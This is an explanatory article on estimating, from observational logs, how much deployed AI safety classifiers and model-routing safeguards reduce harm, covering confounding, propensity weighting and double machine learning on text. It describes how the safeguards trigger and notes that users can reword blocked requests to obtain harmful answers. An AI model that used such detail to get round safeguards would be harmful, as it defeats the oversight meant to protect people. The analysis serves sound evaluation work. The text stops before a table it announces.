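# Estimating the effect of deployed AI safeguards from logs when the inputs are high-dimensional

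## What do a safeguard's logs record, and why do raw comparisons mislead?

A deployed safeguard changes how a live AI product handles a request, based on the request's estimated risk. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use two main kinds. A safety filter blocks a request or a response. A safety routing policy sends a risky request to a different model, usually a less capable or more cautious one, which then answers it. In both cases, a classifier scores how risky the text looks, and the safeguard acts when the score is high enough.

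Anyone who runs such a safeguard will want to know how much harm it prevents and how much it hinders people whose requests were harmless. The easiest evidence to get is an observational log, a record of requests, actions and outcomes in which nobody randomized the actions. Comparing outcomes directly between requests the safeguard acted on and those it left alone is misleading, because it acts on requests that look dangerous, and dangerous requests turn out badly more often with or without it. Comparing deaths in intensive care with deaths on a hospital's other wards has the same problem, because the patients differ before anyone treats them.

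Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, offers methods for such data, and many of them rely on comparing similar cases. Similar cases are fairly easy to find when a few columns, such as age and diagnosis, describe each case. A request to a language model is a text, often with files and a long preceding conversation, and hardly any two are the same. Statisticians call an input like this high-dimensional because a very large number of its features might matter.

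### Three safeguards in use

Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its strongest Claude models. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a request to Fable 5 or 5.1 that trips the biology, chemistry or life sciences safeguards may go to Opus 5 instead, and one about offensive hacking techniques may go to the older Opus 4.8. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, also from Anthropic, lists the fallbacks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Both can send risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and Opus 5.5 also sends some biology requests, and a small set of tasks in the development of frontier language models, to Opus 5. Both block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning without sending them to another model, so the same product works as a router for some topics and a filter for others.

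The classifiers check the latest message along with memory, files, web search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. Anthropic is also adding trust signals about the account to these safeguards. When a classifier fires, Claude re-runs the request on the weaker model, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation instead pauses until they edit the message or resend it to another model. Developers who use the API get no fallback unless they configure one.

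OpenAI used a similar safeguard for Codex, its coding assistant. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page as of June 2026, automated monitors checked for signals of suspicious cyber activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. The checks applied at the account level, and the company planned to move most of them to the request level. Users could regain access to the stronger model by joining a programme for verified users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which introduces that programme, that the monitors might affect developers and security professionals while the company was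 still calibrating them.

ChatGPT's safety routing has a different purpose, which is to move some sensitive conversations to a model that is meant to be more careful and may well be more capable. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a plan to send conversations such as those with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that routing happens message by message, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the destination also depended on the user's selection, with GPT-5 Instant taking over when someone had chosen the automatic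 mode or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking from ChatGPT in February 2026, so these destinations are out of date even if the router otherwise works as before.

### What one row of the log holds

To estimate anything, an analyst needs one row per request with roughly the following in it.

| Field | What it holds | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message and whatever else the model read | Files, search results, memory, earlier turns, account status |
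| Score | The classifier's estimate of risk | The number itself, or the version of the classifier that produced it |
| Action | Block, reroute or nothing, and the model that answered | The reason for the action |
| Response | The text that the user received | The answer that the other model would have given |
| Outcome label | A grader's verdict on whether the response was harmful | Labels for most rows, and anything that happened after the chat |

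How much of this an analyst can see depends on whether they are the provider, a customer or an end user. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a documentation page for developers, shows what a customer's own log can contain. A refusal arrives as a successful response with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category, such as cyber or bio. The record names the model that produced the final answer and lists each attempt, including any that ended in a refusal. The documented fields include no classifier score, so a customer can see that a request was refused but cannot distinguish a request that passed easily from one that almost triggered the classifier. Anthropic presumably has the scores, which would make it much better placed to estimate the safeguard's effect. ChatGPT users in late 2025 had less information than either, because the switch between models became obvious only to those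 who asked about it, as The Decoder reported.

The action column is easy to get wrong. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that analytics built on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback answers. It also notes that a classifier's block and the model's own refusal share the same stop reason, so a log that keeps only that field can't distinguish the safeguard's blocks from refusals the model learned in training. In ChatGPT, the reason for a switch between models can be ambiguous. OpenAI described a general router, introduced with GPT-5, that chooses between models by the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs and the user's stated intent. A row in which a reasoning model answered could record a person in distress or a hard algebra problem, and nobody can tell which without a column for the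 reason. OpenAI also trained that router continuously, on signals that included users switching models, so the rule that determined the action column changed while the log was being collected.

A request is flagged if the classifier scored it as risky, whether or not any action followed, and treated if the safeguard blocked or rerouted it. Many requests meet only one of these definitions. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that some requests trigger a second automated check. If the response passes, the user gets it after a delay, so the request was flagged but not treated. In Anthropic's system, a harmless message can be treated without being flagged, because it can go to the weaker model only because an earlier message triggered the switch. An analyst who uses flags as a proxy for treatment will put both kinds of request in the wrong group.

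Treatment can also mean several things. The same cyber flag on Fable 5 leads to an Opus 4.8 answer for one customer, a bare refusal for a developer who configured no fallback, and a paused conversation for a user who turned off model switching. Anthropic explains that if a classifier fires halfway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so the user reads a reply written by two models. An estimate of "the effect of the safeguard" that pools all of these cases averages over different interventions, weighted by how often each appears in the log. It is better to choose one comparison, such as an Opus 4.8 answer against a Fable 5 answer, and keep only the rows that fit it.

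Unlike rerouting, blocking leaves no response to log. The harmful response rate among blocked requests is therefore zero by definition, and the estimate depends entirely on a guess about how the model would have answered. A request's row in the log also can't record wider outcomes, such as whether the user eventually got dangerous help from any source, because no provider's log shows what a blocked user did next with a competitor's model.

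Even when a log includes an outcome label, that label is its least reliable column. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response in a mental health conversation was desirable. It also estimates that only 0.05% of messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

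When risky messages are rare, the treated group can consist mostly of harmless ones. Suppose 50 messages in 100,000 are risky, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags about 1,050 messages, of which only about 50 are risky. OpenAI has compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the router acts on every flag, and lowers the chance of a harmful reply by ten percentage points for the risky messages and by nothing for the others, its average effect across all flagged messages is about half a percentage point. Noise in the labels could easily hide an effect that small, even though the safeguard works respectably on risky messages.

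### The raw comparison, worked through

An invented example with rounder, less realistic numbers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The log contains 100,000 requests, of which 10,000 are high-risk and 90,000 are low-risk. The router treats 80% of the high-risk requests and 5% of the low-risk ones. Harmful responses occur in 20% of untreated high-risk requests and 10% of treated ones. For low-risk requests, the rates are 1% untreated and 0.4% treated.

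| Requests | Treated | Harmful responses | Untreated | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 2,000 | 400 (20%) |
| Low-risk | 4,500 | 18 (0.4%) | 85,500 | 855 (1%) |
| All | 12,500 | 818 (6.54%) | 87,500 | 1,255 (1.43%) |

The router lowers the rate of harmful responses in both kinds of request, and halves it where it matters most. But in the bottom row, which combines the two kinds, 6.54% of treated requests have harmful responses, compared with 1.43% of untreated ones, so the router appears to raise the rate by 5.1 percentage points.

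The reversal occurs because high-risk requests make up 64% of the treated group but only 2.3% of the untreated group, so the bottom row mostly compares dangerous requests with ordinary ones. This is the Yule–Simpson paradox, which the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) covers in its opening chapter, including the well-known case of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Any safeguard that finds risky requests reasonably well, and reduces their risk without eliminating it, can produce numbers like these. Better targeting makes the raw comparison look worse, because it concentrates the dangerous requests in the treated group.

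### Potential outcomes and the two effects

Statisticians define what the comparison should have measured using two imagined outcomes for every request, called potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the safeguard treats the request and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not, where 1 means a harmful response and 0 a harmless one. The effect on a single request is Y(1) − Y(0). The log never contains this difference because only one of the two outcomes occurs for each request. Running the stored text through the other model later can approximate the missing outcome, but only for the model's answer, not for what a live user would have done with it.

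Averages are more tractable than single cases, but there is more than one average. The average effect is the mean difference in outcome if the safeguard treated every request rather than none:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean over all requests. In the example, treating everything would lower harm by 10 points for the tenth of traffic that is high-risk and by 0.6 points for the rest, which gives 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × (−0.6) = −1.54 points.

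The effect on the treated is the mean difference that the safeguard made for the requests it acted on:

effect on the treated = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

where T is 1 for treated requests and 0 for the others, and the vertical bar means "among". The weights now come from the treated group, 64% high-risk and 36% low-risk, and the answer is 0.64 × (−10) + 0.36 × (−0.6) = −6.6 points.

Both figures are correct, though they differ by a factor of four. The average effect describes sending all traffic to the fallback model, a policy that nobody is likely to propose. The effect on the treated describes the safeguard as it actually ran. Multiplying 6.6 points by the 12,500 treated requests gives about 827 harmful responses prevented, which seems the more useful number for a company deciding whether to keep its router. The 8,000 treated high-risk requests account for 800 of the 827. The other 4,500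 treated requests account for 27, and preventing those meant that 4,500 people with ordinary questions got an answer from a model they had not chosen. Whether that was justified depends on how much helpfulness was lost, which the example leaves out but an analyst could estimate from the same log with a different label.

With this notation it is possible to say exactly what went wrong in the raw comparison. Add and subtract the mean of Y(0) among the treated, and the raw difference splits in two:

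raw difference = effect on the treated + (E[Y(0) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0])

The term in parentheses is selection bias, the gap in harm that would exist between the two groups if the router had done nothing. Without treatment, 1,600 of the treated group's 8,000 high-risk requests and 45 of its 4,500 low-risk ones would have ended in harm, a rate of 13.16%. The untreated group's rate was 1.43%, so selection bias is +11.7 points. Adding the true effect of −6.6 points gives the spurious effect of +5.1 points.

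These comparisons assume that the labels are correct. If the grader misses a tenth of harmful responses and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones as harmful, equally often in both groups, every difference shrinks by the same proportion. The −6.6 becomes −5.9, which is tolerable. Errors that depend on which model answered are much worse. Detailed answers may look more dangerous than vague ones, so a grader might wrongly mark 2% of the stronger model's harmless answers but 1% of the fallback model's. A router with no effect would then seem to reduce harm by almost a percentage point, more than half the average effect in the example.

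### What has to be true before a log can answer

The table above correctly divided requests into high-risk and low-risk, but real logs have no column that does this. Risk level is a confounder, a feature that influences both whether the safeguard acts and the outcome. If the log contains every confounder, the analyst can compare treated with untreated requests within each group, then average the differences. Because this average uses the same group weights for treated and untreated requests, it keeps the sign that the group differences share, and the paradox disappears.

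Unconfoundedness, also called ignorability, is the assumption that among requests with the same recorded features X, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Under this assumption, the untreated high-risk requests show what would have happened to the treated ones without the router. In symbols, E[Y(0) | T = 1, X] = E[Y | T = 0, X]. We can't observe the left side, but we can compute the average on the right from the log.

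In the router example, this means that the 2,000 high-risk requests the router missed must resemble the 8,000 it caught. They may, if the classifier's errors are close to random, but a classifier misses requests for reasons. Some users disguise what they want, and a disguised request may get past the model's own training as well as the classifier, which would make a harmful answer more likely. Suppose that, without the router, only 12% of the caught requests would have ended badly, compared with 20% of the missed ones. The log would be the same, but the effect on the treated would shrink from −6.6 points to −1.5. No statistical test on the log can distinguish this case from one in which the caught and missed requests are alike, because the two differ only in outcomes that never occurred.

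The degree of disguise is then a hidden confounder, meaning one that the analyst's log does not record. Real safeguards have many possible hidden confounders, and some have little to do with the text. OpenAI exempted verified security professionals from its Codex rerouting, and they surely ask different questions from other users. If the log omits account status, the analyst ends up comparing exempt professionals with other users who were rerouted. Anthropic's account trust signals could also be a hidden confounder, as could the setting that lets users turn off automatic fallback, if mostly people in sensitive fields find it.

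A variable can affect treatment without being a confounder. According to Anthropic, if the fallback model is overloaded or has hit its rate limit, the API makes no fallback attempt and returns the refusal. Whether a flagged request gets a weaker answer or none at all therefore depends partly on server load. If load is unrelated to what people ask, this variation does not confound the comparison and even helps, because it assigns similar requests to different treatments almost at random. That assumption may fail, since load and the kinds of requests people send may both vary with the time of day.

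The propensity score, written e(X), is the probability that a request with recorded features X is treated. In the example, it is 0.8 for high-risk requests and 0.05 for low-risk ones. Overlap is the condition that e(X) lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that requests with the same features could have been either treated or untreated. If the router had treated every high-risk request, the log would contain no untreated ones to compare them with, and more data from the same router would not help. Estimating the effect on the treated requires only that e(X) be below 1, which means that every kind of request the router treats must sometimes go untreated. Kinds that it never treats are not a problem because they get no weight in this estimate.

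These requirements can conflict. If a safeguard follows a strict rule based on a recorded score, there is little room for hidden confounders, but there is also no overlap, because it treats all inputs with the same score the same way. If it treats inputs with the same score differently, there is overlap, but whatever caused the difference may be a hidden confounder.

### Message, conversation or account

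So far we have counted each row as a separate case. That requires one more assumption, no interference, which means that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcome. This is usually safe to assume when two strangers each take a pill, but it is less safe for messages in the same chat, because the treatment of one message can affect the outcome of another.

Anthropic's fallback breaks the assumption by design. If a classifier flags the third message in a ten-message conversation and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker fallback model answers that message and the remaining seven. An analyst who counts flags would find one treated message and nine untreated ones, even though the fallback model answered seven of those nine. Counting by serving model gives eight treated messages, which is correct by the definition above. But messages four to ten were treated because of message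 three, so adjusting for the text of message seven alone, for example, would miss the confounder.

The API has its own version, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. After a fallback, later requests in the same conversation that have fallback enabled skip the requested model and go to the model that answered. This lasts about an hour, and Anthropic describes it as best-effort, so the requested model may run again at any time. A turn routed this way has no fallback marker in its content, because no model declined it, so the analyst has to infer the treatment from the list of attempts.

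Carry-over also occurs when users reword a blocked request. Anthropic tells users that editing the message before retrying often helps, and OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower scope. Suppose someone gets a refusal, rewords the request, and receives a harmful answer. The log then contains a treated row without harm and an untreated row with harm. A message-level comparison would make this look like evidence that the safeguard works, even though the person got what they wanted on the second attempt. The wording of the second message is also a result of the first block, so it does not belong among the features an analyst adjusts for when estimating that block's effect.

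Treating each message as a unit suits ChatGPT's routing somewhat better, since the switch lasts for single messages. The fit is still imperfect because the safer model's reply stays in the conversation, where it can influence the user and whichever model answers next. A message's risk can also depend on earlier messages. OpenAI has pointed out that a request that looks ordinary alone may mean something very different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

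Taking the whole conversation as the unit deals with most of this. Treatment becomes "the safeguard switched models at some point" and the outcome becomes "at least one harmful response". But longer conversations are more likely to be treated. If each message has a 1% chance of a flag, a conversation of two messages has about a 2% chance of treatment and one of fifty messages has almost 40%. Long conversations also offer more opportunities for a harmful response, so length is a confounder. It may also be partly an effect of the treatment, since a switch to a weaker model may make people give up early. A cleaner design compares conversations at their first flag with similar conversations that had reached the same turn without a switch, and counts harm from that turn on. *A First Course in Causal Inference* has a chapter on time-varying treatment, which covers more elaborate methods for treatments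 that start, stop and start again.

For some safeguards, even a whole conversation is too small a unit to contain the effect. In a help article from June 2026, OpenAI explained that many risky cybersecurity or biology requests from one account could lead to additional checks on all of that account's requests, whatever their subject, and that activity in Codex could affect requests in ChatGPT once the same models were available there. The July version no longer has this passage, so the mechanism may have changed. The effect can also spread to other people. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an API customer can lose access to the most cyber-capable models if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned if the customer has given its end users separate identifiers, but otherwise it may suspend the whole organization. In that case, an employee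 who wanted help with a spreadsheet script loses the model because of a colleague's activity, and the organization is the smallest unit that contains the effect.

Session-level records can overcount treated agents when several automated agents work in one session. Bricken and colleagues note that only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model, while the others continue with Fable 5. A session-level record would mark all of them as treated.

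The sensible rule is to choose the smallest unit that contains the safeguard's consequences. For Anthropic's apps this is usually the conversation, and for OpenAI's suspensions it is the account or the organization. Larger units leave fewer observations. A log of 100,000 messages in conversations of ten holds only 10,000 conversations, and even fewer accounts. Each larger unit also contains far more text, which makes it harder to match. Pairs of similar messages are not too hard to find, but pairs of conversations that are alike in everything that affected both the router and the outcome are much rarer, and the analyst needs thousands of them.

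## How does adjustment work when the confounder is a long text?

With only two kinds of request, adjusting for risk is simple arithmetic. In the invented log of 100,000 requests, the router treated 80% of high-risk requests and 5% of low-risk ones, so each treated high-risk request represents 1/0.8 = 1.25 high-risk requests, and each treated low-risk request represents 1/0.05 = 20 low-risk ones. The 800 harmful responses in the treated high-risk group therefore count as 1,000, and the 18 in the treated low-risk group count as 360. The total is 1,360, so the harm rate would be 1.36% if the router treated every request. The untreated groups had 400 harmful responses to high-risk requests and 855 to low-risk ones. Dividing these by the chances of not being treated, 0.2 and 0.95, gives a total of 2,900, or a harm rate of 2.90% if the router treated none. The difference, −1.54 percentage points,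 is the correct average effect.

This method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each request by the inverse of the probability of the action it received. Estimating the effect on the treated requires different weights. Each treated request counts once, and each untreated request counts e(X)/(1 − e(X)) times, which is 4 for high-risk requests and about 0.053 for low-risk ones. The weighted harm rate among untreated requests is again 13.16%, the rate the treated group would have had without the router, so the effect is again −6.6 points.

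The probabilities 0.8 and 0.05 came from counting requests in each group. Counting fails when the confounder is a long text, because nearly every text occurs only once and is either treated or untreated. A model has to predict each text's probability of treatment from whether other texts were treated.

*Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) distinguishes two ways for text to matter. It can be a proxy for an unrecorded confounder, as when someone's social media posts reveal their occupation, or the language itself can be the confounder. One of the reviewed studies, in a setting similar to a safety filter, estimated how censorship on the Chinese platform Weibo affected users' later posting, adjusting for the content of their posts. Text matters in both ways in a safeguard's log. The classifier's decision depends on the wording, so wording directly affects treatment,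 and the text also hints at what the user wants, which can affect the outcome.

### Three estimators

Let X be the text and any other recorded features. In practice, X usually contains an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Assume for now that the embedding keeps everything that matters. The analyst can train up to three models on the log. The propensity model e(X) predicts the chance of treatment, m₁(X) predicts the chance of a harmful response for treated requests, and m₀(X) does the same for untreated ones.

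Outcome regression uses only the predictions of harm:

average effect = mean of [m₁(X) − m₀(X)]

Inverse propensity weighting uses only the chance of treatment:

average effect = mean of [T·Y/e(X) − (1 − T)·Y/(1 − e(X))]

The augmented estimator starts from outcome regression and corrects it with weighted prediction errors:

average effect = mean of [m₁(X) − m₀(X) + T·(Y − m₁(X))/e(X) − (1 − T)·(Y − m₀(X))/(1 − e(X))]

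The augmented estimator is doubly robust: it converges on the right answer if either the outcome models or the propensity model is correct. For example, an outcome model that ignores the text might predict 6.54% harm for every treated request and 1.43% for every untreated one. Outcome regression with this model reproduces the misleading raw difference of +5.1 points. The augmented estimator corrects the predictions using the propensity scores, which are assumed here to be the true ones. Under treatment, the prediction is 3.46 points too low for the high-risk tenth of traffic and 6.14 points too high for the rest, so the correction is 0.1 × 3.46 − 0.9 × 6.14 = −5.18 points. This gives the right harm rate under treatment, 6.54 − 5.18 = 1.36%. The same method gives 2.90% without treatment.

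If the outcome model is correct and the propensity model is wrong, the prediction errors average to zero within each risk group, so the wrong weights add no bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* motivates the estimator as a way to reduce both the variance of weighting and the bias of outcome regression. The estimator does not protect against a hidden confounder, because "correct" here means correct given the features in X.

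A doubly robust estimator for the effect on the treated is slightly simpler, because the log already contains the treated requests' outcomes under treatment. With n₁ treated requests, it is

effect on the treated = (1/n₁) × sum of [T·(Y − m₀(X)) − (1 − T)·(Y − m₀(X))·e(X)/(1 − e(X))]

Estimating this effect does not require m₁. This is convenient when a safeguard treats few requests, because there would be little data to fit m₁.

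### Double machine learning, step by step

Machine learning models bring two problems. They smooth or shrink their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which makes the predictions systematically wrong in places. They can also memorize their training data, and a long text contains many details to memorize. Double machine learning addresses both problems. The method goes back to *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) showed how to apply it to the average effect and the effect on the treated. In this method, e, m₁ and m₀ are called nuisance models because the analyst needs them only to estimate the effect.

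The defence against smoothing is to average a score, meaning a quantity that changes very little when the nuisance models have small errors. The bracket in the augmented formula is such a score. Suppose the propensity model gives high-risk requests 0.7 instead of 0.8, and the outcome model predicts 12% harm for treated high-risk requests instead of 10%. The true harm rate under universal treatment is 1.36%. Weighting alone overshoots it by 0.14 points and outcome regression alone by 0.20 points. The augmented estimator misses by 0.03 points, because its error depends on the product of the two models' errors. Small errors in the nuisance models therefore have no first-order effect on the average score, a property called Neyman orthogonality.

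The defence against memorization is cross-fitting, which means that no model ever makes a prediction for a request it was trained on. If m₀ has seen a request's outcome, it may simply return it. The prediction error is then zero, and the correction disappears exactly where the estimate needed it. The whole procedure is short:

1. Split the log at random into K parts, usually 5 or 10. If requests from one account resemble each other, keep each account in a single part.
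2. Set one part aside and train the propensity and outcome models on the others.
3. Use these models to compute the score for every request in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then average all the scores. That average is the estimate.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the scores by √n to get the standard error, where n is the number of requests. If requests within an account are related, use a standard error clustered by account.

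Different random splits of the data give somewhat different answers, so *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) recommends running the procedure several times and reporting the median. In its analysis of how hospital admission affects medical spending, one estimate based on 176 treated and 228 untreated observations ranged from about $3,200 to $3,490 over five splits, a spread of roughly 30% of the standard error.

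They also used a simulation built on survey data from 9,915 American households to measure how much each ingredient helps. The treatment was eligibility for a 401(k) pension plan, and its true effect on a household's financial assets was about $6,889. All the estimators used random forests, which average many decision trees.

| Estimator | Average bias | How often the 95% interval held the truth |
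|---|---|---|
| Augmented, with cross-fitting | $47 | 94.5% |
| Augmented, without cross-fitting | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome regression, with cross-fitting | $595 | 83.4% |
| Inverse weighting, with cross-fitting | $756 | 85.1% |

The score mattered more than cross-fitting here, but that depends on the problem. Another of their simulations had 1,000 observations and used 200 instruments, variables that shift the treatment and affect the outcome only through it. Without cross-fitting, boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave 95% intervals that missed the true value in all 1,000 runs. With cross-fitting, the intervals contained it 96% of the time. A text embedding with hundreds of coordinates seems closer to this case than to the pension data, which had only a handful of columns.

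### How accurate the two models must be

Sampling noise in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If bias from the nuisance models shrinks more slowly than that, a bigger log makes the confidence interval more likely to miss the true effect, because the interval narrows faster than the bias shrinks. The bias is roughly the product of the propensity model's error and the outcome model's error, so this product has to shrink faster than 1/√n. The usual benchmark is for each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), but one can shrink more slowly if the other shrinks fast enough to compensate.

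Shrinking the error at n^(−1/4) is very demanding for a function of many variables, even though halving the error at that rate takes only sixteen times as much data. If the analyst knows only that the function has no sudden jumps (technically, that it is Lipschitz), the best possible rate for d variables is n^(−1/(2+d)). The embeddings from BERT, an older language model that researchers still use often, have 768 coordinates, so halving the error would take 2^770 times as much data, which is more than any provider's log will ever contain. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) benchmark for a high-dimensional function without some simplifying structure. Every application of double machine learning to text therefore relies on an assumption about structure, even if the analyst doesn't state it.

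Sparsity is one such structure. If the function is linear and depends on only p of the d coordinates, the error can shrink like √(p·log(d/p)/n). With 10 relevant coordinates out of 768 and 100,000 requests, this is about 0.02, ignoring constants, compared with 0.056 for n^(−1/4). The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, uses this sparsity. It suits word features, since a few hundred words might carry most of the information about risk.

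Assuming that risk depends on only a few coordinates makes much less sense for embeddings, according to *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025). The next layer of the network can undo any rotation of the embedding and produce the same output, so training gives no reason for risk to line up with a few particular coordinates. Even if it did in one version of the embedding, almost any rotation would spread the risk signal across all the coordinates. Random forests and boosted trees have a similar weakness because they split on one coordinate at a time.

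Embeddings have hundreds of coordinates but may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional in a three-dimensional room. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change this lower number, called the intrinsic dimension. For chest X-rays, Schulte and colleagues estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 12 in embeddings with 1,024 coordinates. The estimator's convergence rate then depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of coordinates.

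Even that is not enough on its own. For a function with s bounded derivatives on a surface of dimension d, the error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+d)), which reaches n^(−1/4) only when s is at least d/2. Thirty dimensions would require fifteen derivatives, more than anyone can reasonably assume. Schulte and colleagues therefore also assume that the function is built in steps, each combining only a few quantities. For example, the chance of a harmful response might depend on how dangerous the topic is and how specific the question is, and each of these might depend on a few simpler features. They prove that neural networks can use this structure, and that double machine learning then gives valid confidence intervals, provided each step has fewer inputs than twice its number of derivatives. The assumption is plausible for risk, but an analyst can't check it from a log.

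Their experiments support part of the argument. They computed BERT embeddings of 50,000 film reviews and simulated a treatment and an outcome that both depended on whether the review was positive. The unadjusted estimate had a strong negative bias. Double machine learning with the lasso or random forests was still biased, while linear regression without sparsity gave unbiased estimates and good intervals. In a harder test on the X-rays, where the confounding followed a more complicated pattern, only the version with neural networks had valid intervals. But the simulation generated that confounding from a five-number summary of each embedding, so it met the assumptions by design. Real confounding in a safeguard's log may not meet them.

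The ranking of models was less clear on real text data, when Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 job postings from Amazon's MTurk platform. They estimated how pay affects the time until someone takes a job, with the job's title and description among the confounders. They ran the same analysis with twelve machine learning models, using both embeddings and hand-made features, and got estimates from −3.9 to 2.1. The highest estimate implies that raising pay by 10% would make a job take more than 20% longer to fill, which is implausible. Three versions of boosted trees predicted both pay and waiting time far better than the other models, and they gave estimates between −0.04 and −0.06. The neural networks, which should do well according to Schulte and colleagues' theory, explained less than 4% of the variation in waiting time.

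It is evidently hard to tell from theory which model will work on a given log. It is safer to try several kinds and compare their accuracy on held-out requests, using the predictions that cross-fitting already produces. Ahrens and colleagues also combined all twelve models, weighting them by predictive accuracy, and got an estimate of −0.054 with a standard error of 0.020. For safeguards, an analyst should compare models with each other rather than with an absolute standard, because harm is rare and partly random. In the running example, even the perfect outcome model for untreated requests, which uses each request's risk group, explains only about 6% of the variation.

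Treatment is easier to predict for a safeguard than in a job market, because a classifier assigns treatment based on the text. A provider that logs the classifier's score can predict treatment very accurately, and the outcome model can then be mediocre. But very accurate predictions of treatment are probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves few comparable treated and untreated requests.

### Which text the analyst may adjust for

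Some of the text in the log would bias the estimate if it were included in X. Keith and colleagues give the standard rule for choosing features, the backdoor criterion. The features must block every path through which a common cause links treatment and outcome, and none may be a consequence of the treatment. Timestamps usually settle the second condition, because a message written before the safeguard acted can't be a result of that action. The user's request, the earlier conversation, attached files and search results can all be included. The classifier may have read all of them, so leaving one out could create a hidden confounder.

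When the safeguard acts on the request, the text used for adjustment should exclude the response and everything after it. Many logs store a conversation as one document, so it is easy to embed all of it by mistake. The grader labelled the response, so a good outcome model could predict the label from that text alone. It would then predict the same harm for two equally harmful responses whichever model wrote them, and m₁(X) − m₀(X) would be close to zero in every row. The analyst would conclude that the router does nothing, however much harm it had prevented. The propensity model would also fail if the stored conversation included a notice naming the fallback model, because the text would reveal the treatment and e(X) would be 0 or 1.

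Deleting the response but keeping the user's later messages doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a router sends a random half of requests to a weaker model, and this treatment has no effect on harm. Half of the users are determined, and 30% of their conversations end in harm. The other half are casual, and 10% of theirs do. Everyone who gets the weaker model's answer asks again for more detail, but only determined users do so after the stronger model's answer. Among conversations with a follow-up, the treated ones come from an even mix of users and have a harm rate of 20%, while the untreated ones all come from determined users and have a rate of 30%. Adjusting for the follow-up therefore makes the router appear to cut harm by ten percentage points. Statisticians call a variable like this a collider, because both the treatment and another cause of the outcome influence it.

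A timestamp alone is not always enough to decide what to adjust for. When Anthropic's classifier fires halfway through a streamed answer, the first half came before the action and may have triggered it, so the analyst can treat it as a confounder. An answer that streamed to the end has no such halfway point, so the analyst has to cut it at a comparable place before comparing the two. Account-level features can also change after the request. A trust score looked up today, for example, may reflect later flags, so the log should store its value at the time of the request. If an earlier flag had already moved the conversation to a weaker model, the turns since then are consequences of that switch, even though they precede the message under study.

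Keith and colleagues leave open whether an analyst can adjust for only the confounders in a text that also contains colliders. In a safeguard's log, the analyst can avoid most of that difficulty by cutting the text off at the first action.

### Removing known confounders from logged outcomes

Another approach first estimates how much a known confounder contributed to each logged outcome and subtracts that amount. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) does this with DeconfoundLM, a method for training a language model on a company's records of how well past texts performed, such as how many people clicked on a headline. The text is the treatment in this setting, whereas in a safeguard's log it is the confounder.

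Loghmani first shows what can go wrong without a correction. On a question-and-answer site for academics, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores, apparently because more people are reading. He added the phrase "Happy Monday!" to the Monday answers. After a small model was trained to imitate the answers, 13.7% of its outputs contained "Happy", about the one in seven expected from the data. After further training to prefer higher-scoring answers, the figure rose to 21.2%, because the model had learned to treat the greeting as making an answer better.

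DeconfoundLM assumes that each outcome is a sum,

outcome = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise

It estimates h, subtracts it from the outcome, and trains a reward model on the remainder. The reward model predicts how good a text is, and a second language model learns to write texts the reward model rates highly. Loghmani estimated h with an instrument but notes that double machine learning could also estimate it.

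He tested the method by simulation, with a model writing headlines for sports articles. A headline's true quality was how positive it sounded, and its logged performance was that quality plus a tenth of the team's popularity, plus noise. In the easy version, popularity depended only on the team's region. In the hard version, popularity also fell steeply as headlines became more positive. Substituting the hard version's popularity formula into the performance formula lowers the coefficient on positivity from 1 to −0.05, so more positive headlines perform slightly worse in the raw log. The table gives the average positivity of the headlines that each model wrote for 3,000 new articles.

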